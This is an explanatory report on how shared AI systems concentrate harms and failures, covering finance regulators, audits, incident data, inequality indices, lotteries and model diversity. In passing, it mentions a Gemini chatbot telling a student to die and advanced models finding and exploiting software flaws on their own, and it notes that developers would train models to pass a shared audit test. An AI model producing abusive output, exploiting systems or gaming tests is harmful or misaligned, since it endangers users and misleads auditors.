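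More capable AI could give attackers more of these opportunities. The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) June draft says that some advanced models can find and exploit software flaws on their own, which leaves defenders less time to fix them. In August 2026, the FSB (2026) said its most immediate concern about the most advanced AI models was their effect on cyber risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned finance ministers in a letter that this effect could undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers. Unlike the theft through MOVEit, a financial crisis caused by a flaw in a shared AI model is still a forecast.

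### When sharing is safer

A shared system may fail less often than the systems it replaces. Suppose the 1,000 hospitals replace their own systems, which each fail in 1% of years, with a shared one that fails in 0.2%. The average number of hospital failures falls from 10 a year to 2, but all 1,000 hospitals now fail together, in one year out of 500. If a failure does the same harm whether or not other hospitals fail too, sharing is better. It is worse only if a simultaneous failure does more than five times as much harm per hospital as an isolated one.

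For some services, many failures at once are plausibly worse than the same number at different times. A patient can go to another hospital if only one has failed. But if the service is a chatbot that answers questions about parking, 1,000 simultaneous failures are probably no worse than 1,000 separate ones.

Sharing a system can also help people find faults sooner. Suppose a fault appears once in a million transactions and each hospital handles 1,000 a day. A hospital with its own system would take nearly three years, on average, to first see the fault. If 1,000 hospitals share the system, one of them will usually see it within a day or two, and the supplier can fix it for everyone. This advantage disappears if the fault affects every hospital the first time it appears, as a bug triggered by a particular date would.

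How quickly a supplier can fix a fault depends on where the software runs. When Cloudflare corrected its file, its customers' websites started working again without customers having to repair anything. CrowdStrike's software ran on customers' own computers, so many of them needed repairs one by one. Similarly, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can correct it for all users at once, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of firms have already downloaded. Those firms' copies may all have the same flaw, and the firms may fix it at different times or never.

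Correlated failures can be better than independent ones when a task needs several institutions to work at once. Suppose a payment has to pass through ten banks, each of which is out of service 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, at least one bank will be down 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and the payment will fail. If they all go down together, it fails only 1% of the time. But if a customer needs only one of the ten banks to work, shared outages are worse, because they leave the customer without a bank 1% of the time, while independent outages would almost never do so. One customer may need all ten banks while another needs only one, so making the banks' systems more independent could harm the first customer and help the second.

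## Measuring and reducing unequal and linked harms

A regulator who wants to know whom AI harms, and how often, can start with two kinds of public record: databases of AI incidents, which several organisations compile largely from news reports, and the main risks that listed companies disclose to investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Whose Risks Count?* to find out which harms companies had warned about.

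### Incidents and company filings

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They then looked for filings that the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

Most incidents had no filings to compare. In 6,771 cases, no SEC-registered company had supplied or used the AI system. The study therefore leaves out OpenAI, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Another 329 incidents had no suitable filing before or after them, which left 1,901.

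Malicious use accounted for 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 left at this stage, partly because nearly half of the malicious cases had no named company responsible for the AI. The comparison therefore covers accidents much better than fraud.

For 1,049 of the 1,901 incidents (55%), the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk. Companies disclosed it afterwards in only 99 of those cases. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is mainly because companies disclose the risks that may cost them money. Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Someone who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, which may cost the company money, whereas damage to public debate harms everybody a little and rarely gives any one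 person a claim.

Company filings that mention a risk may not mention its victims. Companies had disclosed the type of risk before or after 951 of the incidents. For 365 of these (38%), the filings described harm only to the company, through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. The share was 64% for failures and limitations of the AI system itself.

This partly supports the charge that risk assessment overlooks some victims. But SEC filings exist to protect investors, so a company may be following the rules when it leaves out a harm that costs them nothing. Disclosure has also expanded quickly, and the share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups or society in non-economic ways, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then.

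That improvement may be smaller than it looks. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI, so a company could count as disclosing discrimination by saying that its algorithms might be biased. Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest requiring companies to disclose harm to other people even when it costs investors nothing, or fining companies for that harm so that it does cost them. They cite research finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. Mines may be an unusually favourable case, though, because everyone can agree on what counts as an injury.

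### What experts rank highest

Experts could in principle correct for what the records miss. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

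| | Highest average severity, out of 5 | Most often among an expert's top three concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralisation (3.47) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

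Neither list includes discrimination, unequal performance across groups, or the category that combines fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Manipulation of whole populations does appear, as part of disinformation and influence. The severity scores are so close that the order within the top five means little.

The scale helps explain the result. It has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and catastrophic means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. "Clear to systemic discrimination" counts as minor, the same level as a financial loss of between $10,000 and $1 million, such as a fraud that takes $200,000 from one pensioner. Discrimination has to become "widespread to institutionalized" to reach the middle level.

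MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, also instructed experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm. A system that did moderate damage to people's finances, privacy and rights would therefore score no higher than one that did moderate damage only to their finances. This rule is sensible for finding possible catastrophes but poorly suited to showing who bears repeated smaller harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm.

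Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain groups of patients look healthier than they are, so those patients are less likely to receive transplants. In the survey's comments, one expert asked whether an assessor should count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what the most plausible alternative would cause. The second number could be much smaller if the alternative is a blood test that many of the same patients can't afford.

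Rankings of single risks also leave out how the risks are linked. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing more is done to reduce them. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 catastrophes happened together or not at all, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and think catastrophes are probably correlated. They also note that experts on a subject tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

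### Harms that no single victim can see

Someone hit by a self-driving car knows that something has gone wrong and roughly what caused it. A borrower who is wrongly refused a loan knows only that the lender said no. She would have to know how the lender treated other applicants to discover discrimination, and whether other lenders use the same software to discover a shared mistake.

Few such cases reach the news, so the databases contain few of them. Suppose a crash has a 50% chance of producing a report and a wrongful refusal has a one-in-100,000 chance. Ten crashes would produce about five reports, while 10,000 wrongful refusals would have about a 10% chance of producing any.

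Even when harms are reported, a count of incidents doesn't show how many people each one harmed, or how often. Allmendinger and colleagues treated each harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, so a lending model that wrongly refused 10,000 people for a year could count the same as a conversation in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

### Audits of each position

The most direct way to find unequal harm is to compare groups. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to get an independent audit of software that substantially helps them decide whom to hire or promote. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no passing score, so it relies on publicity and the risk of a discrimination lawsuit.

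Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found only 18 published audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its software doesn't play a large enough role to be covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

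The city's rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This saves small employers money, but pooling can hide a large gap at one position, as it did in the pymetrics records.

Auditing each position separately would catch more of these gaps but would need many more applicants. If an employer selects 60% of one group and 45% of another, an auditor would need about 170 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Many positions attract fewer applicants than that, and many applicants won't state their race. An auditor could instead combine similar positions that use the same model, so that a problem in finance jobs isn't missed because they were analyzed together with warehouse jobs.

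Neither kind of audit would have found what happened to Kyle Behm, whom several employers apparently rejected because of a mental health condition. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to compare results by disability or age. Even if it did, comparing groups couldn't show that every employer had rejected the same person.

### Indices of concentration

Another proposal is to measure how unevenly harm falls and to act first where it is most concentrated. Vei and colleagues designed an index for this purpose, called AIH, that doesn't require anyone to put a number on severity. An assessor only has to rank the affected groups, such as investors, workers and vulnerable people, by how severely AI could harm them. If there are M groups, and group j suffers a share fⱼ of the incidents, the index works out as:

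AIH = Σ fⱼ × (2j − 1)/(2M)

The table shows four examples with three groups, ranked from investors (1) to vulnerable people (3).

| Investors' share of incidents | Workers' share | Vulnerable people's share | AIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 0.50 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.83 |

The top two rows have the same score, although harm is spread evenly in one and falls entirely on workers in the other, because the index is an average of the groups' ranks. It is useful for showing whether harm tends to fall on the groups that the assessor put near the top, but it doesn't measure concentration in the ordinary sense.

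Vei and colleagues applied their index to 816 expert annotations of incidents and found the highest scores for political and physical harms. The index is easy to calculate because it uses existing databases, but it has the same gaps they do. If few wrongful refusals reach the news, an index based on news reports won't show that the same people keep suffering them.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, comes closer to measuring concentration. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Applied to the number of wrongful refusals each person receives in the example of the ten lenders, it gives these results:

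| Version | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, equal rates | 0.50 |
| Independent errors, unequal rates | 0.73 |
| One shared algorithm | 0.90 |
| One day of total failure | 0 |

The Gini index ranks the first three versions sensibly, but chance alone produces a score of 0.50, so an assessor needs to compare the result with what chance would produce. The day of total failure scores 0, meaning perfect equality, because everyone receives exactly one refusal, so a regulator who relied on the index would detect the shared algorithm but miss the outage.

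### Records linked across employers and lenders

Calculating the Gini index and counting systemic rejection both require linked records. US mortgage lenders already report the result of each application to the government, usually with the applicant's race, sex and income. But these reports don't show when the same person has applied to several lenders, so ten refusals could be for one applicant or for ten different ones.

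Lenders could link records without sharing names. Each lender would turn an applicant's tax number into a code, using a secret key that all the lenders share. The same person would have the same code at every lender, so a statistics office could count refusals by code. A random sample of applicants would be enough. If one applicant in ten were refused by every lender, a sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate between 8% and 12%.

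The main danger is that a list of people whom every lender refuses could become a reason to refuse them. This has happened without AI. In 2009 Britain's data-protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on more than 3,000 construction workers, many of them trade unionists, and sold information to building firms. Replacing tax numbers with codes offers some protection, but anyone who obtained the key could run a list of tax numbers through it and identify the people. A statistics office should therefore hold the data, keep it from lenders, and publish only totals.

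Linked records would also not prove that the refusals were mistakes. If nine lenders refuse someone and the tenth lends to her, whether she repays is some evidence of whether the nine were right. There is no such evidence for people refused by all ten. A lender could get it by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. This would cost money because some would default, but it is the most reliable way to learn whether the model is wrong about these applicants.

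### Tracking suppliers and testing for failure

Linked personal records would reveal an outage only after it had happened. To anticipate one, a regulator needs to know which institutions depend on the same supplier. EU financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and supervisors used these to help decide which suppliers to name as critical. Employers don't have to keep comparable registers.

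A useful register would have to list the models and data centres behind each product, as well as the vendor's name. It would quickly go out of date, because vendors can change models without telling their customers. A complete register would also help attackers by showing them which flaw would affect the most institutions.

Regulators can then run stress tests, in which they assume that a shared model has failed and work out what would happen next. This way they don't need to estimate the probability of an event that may never have occurred. Suppose a bank's model checks 10,000 payments a day, and its staff can check 2,000 a day by hand. A three-day outage would leave 24,000 payments waiting. If the model can check 12,000 a day once it is working again, clearing the backlog on top of new payments would take another 12 days, and the bank may have planned only for the outage itself.

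An emergency plan that works for one bank may fail when several banks rely on it at once. Ten banks might each plan to hire the same contractors or switch to the same backup model, although the contractors or the model could serve only two of them. A regulator would therefore have to test all ten banks at the same time. Preparing for such an emergency includes paying staff to keep practising work that a model normally does, and paying for spare capacity that may stand idle for years.

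Outages are also easier to test for than shared errors, because everybody notices when a model stops, but a model that gives everyone the same bad answer may go unnoticed. Regulators could look for shared errors by sending the same set of made-up applications to several institutions and comparing the results. This would reveal shared decisions even when vendors won't say what their products are built on, but the set would have to be varied enough to include the kinds of people the models misjudge.

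### Lotteries for some of the places

Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that decision-makers should often distribute scarce goods partly by chance. A model's score is an uncertain estimate of how strong someone's claim is. If an employer always picks the highest-scoring applicants, it rejects a person just below the cutoff even when the difference in scores is too small to be meaningful. If other employers select by the same scores, they reject that person too.

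Suppose an employer has 100 interviews to offer. It gives 60 to the highest-scoring applicants and draws lots for the other 40 among the next 100, so each person in the lottery has a 40% chance of an interview. If ten employers use the same scores but hold separate lotteries, only about 0.6% of the people in the lottery group (0.6¹⁰) would miss out at all ten. Without lotteries, the bottom 60 of those 100 would get no interview from any of the employers.

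Critics may object that better applicants deserve the places. Jain, Creel and Wilson can answer that the scores don't reliably show who is better near the cutoff, and that an employer can rely less on chance where the scores are more certain. The more informative the scores are, the more suitable applicants the employer misses by drawing lots. Suppose the chance that an applicant would do well in the job rises evenly from 50% at the bottom of the band to 60% at the top. The 40 applicants with the highest scores would have an average chance of 58%, compared with 55% for applicants chosen by lot. By drawing lots, the employer would interview about one fewer suitable person out of 100.

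This loss is small in the example, but it would be larger when hiring surgeons or pilots, because a slightly worse choice could kill people. An employer might also do better to pay for a second, different test than to choose at random between applicants. A lottery near the cutoff would not help a capable person whom the shared model scores far below it. To help that person, an employer would have to give some chance to people with very low scores, most of whom may be unsuitable.

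Lotteries are practical, at least outside hiring. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between research proposals when its reviewers can't tell which is better. Applicants may accept a lottery more readily from a funder that has read their proposals than from an employer whose software has processed their CVs in a second.

### Models that fail on different people

Developers can try to build models that make different mistakes instead of randomizing decisions. Buying models from different vendors doesn't reliably achieve this, because those models often share errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked when several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together.

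Whether adding more models helps depends on where a mistake comes from. It may not help when the training data includes nobody like the applicant. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants have an unusual career history, and developers train several models on the same random sample of 100 qualified applicants. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the sample includes nobody with that history, in which case all the models may reject such people. With 500 qualified applicants in the sample, the chance falls to 0.7%.

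Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable in the worst case. To reduce the probability of a shared failure to γ, developers may need to multiply the amount of data by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). Adding models trained on the same inadequate data gives developers a false sense of security.

Other mistakes come from random choices that the training software makes, such as the order in which it reads examples. In that case, training again on the same data with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues show that this works if a model's prediction about a person depends mostly on these random choices and little on which sample the developers happened to collect. Let q be the probability that a single model misjudges the person, and ρ the probability that a new sample would change the prediction when the random choices stay the same. If q is below one half, then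 for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples:

probability that all k models misjudge the person ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 10%, ρ is 1% and there are five models, the limit is about 0.24% (0.3⁵) and holds for at least 90% of samples. Five models trained on separate data would do much better, at 0.001% (0.1⁵), but would need five times as much data as one. Training methods that meet the condition on ρ can need even more. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate data when the number of models is small.

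Developers who can't get more data can divide what they have between models, but each model will usually be less accurate. Suppose 100,000 good borrowers apply to two lenders that share a model, and it wrongly refuses 10% of them. If each lender instead uses a model trained on half the data, the error rate might rise to 12%. Wrongful refusals would rise from 20,000 to 24,000, but the number of people refused by both lenders would fall from 10,000 to 1,440 if the errors were independent. An assessor who counted only refusals would reject this change, but one who cared most about people being refused by both lenders would probably accept it.

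These results are theoretical, and the researchers did not test them on real applicants. The researchers also assumed that the training data gives the right answers, so separate samples would not help if all the models predict the wrong thing, as the hospital algorithm did.

Combining the separate models into one would usually improve accuracy, but anyone the combined model misjudged would again face the same error wherever it was used.

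### Adding up small harms

Many rules, including SB 53, cover an incident only if it is large enough. Suppose a company's AI billing system overcharges 500 customers by $40 every day, for a daily loss of $20,000. A rule that treated each day as a separate incident and applied only to incidents of at least $1 million would never cover these losses. A running total would reach $1 million on day 50 and $7.3 million after a year.

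Under the EU's reporting rules for financial firms, computer failures that are individually too small to report count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent cause and together meet the reporting criteria. AI laws could copy this, but they would need to define "the same cause", because a company could otherwise describe each failure as a separate problem. A shared cause is harder to identify in a language model than in a billing program, since the same weakness can produce many different mistakes.

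A threshold for total harm would also treat large companies differently from small ones. A service with 500 million users would cause $1 million in harm by costing each user a fifth of a cent. Regulators could avoid this by also requiring a minimum loss per victim, but then a company that took a few cents from every user would be exempt.

Company-wide totals don't show whether the same people are harmed repeatedly, so regulators need totals for each person. Radiation workers, for example, wear badges that record their exposure, and the law limits each worker's total dose over a period rather than the dose from each exposure. A similar rule for AI might require a human review after a person's third automated refusal. A single company could apply this rule to its own decisions, but applying it across companies would require linked records, and companies that saw the number of refusals might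 hold it against the applicant.

### When the remedies conflict

A remedy for one pattern of harm can make another worse. The clearest conflict is between auditing one system thoroughly and keeping many systems in use.

Suppose the ten lenders' errors are independent at first, so that practically none of the 100,000 wrongful refusals leave anyone without a loan. The lenders then adopt one shared algorithm, and because auditors can concentrate on it, they find and fix half of its mistakes. Wrongful refusals fall to 50,000, but 5,000 people are now refused by all ten lenders. The shared system is worse only if losing all access to credit harms one person more than 20 scattered refusals harm 20 people. Reasonable assessors could disagree about that, and the answer may differ between a mortgage and a store card.

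Keeping ten systems also makes each one harder to audit. If each serves a tenth of the applicants, an auditor who needs 170 people from a small group will wait ten times as long to test each system as to test a shared one. Ten systems also need ten sets of security updates, and the smallest vendors may be slow to provide them.

Lenders could reduce this conflict by sharing tests instead of models. A common set of test applications, with known outcomes and enough people from small groups, would make ten separate audits cheaper and easier to compare. But developers would soon train their models to pass it. If the test included nobody like the people the models misjudge, all ten models could pass and still make the same mistake.
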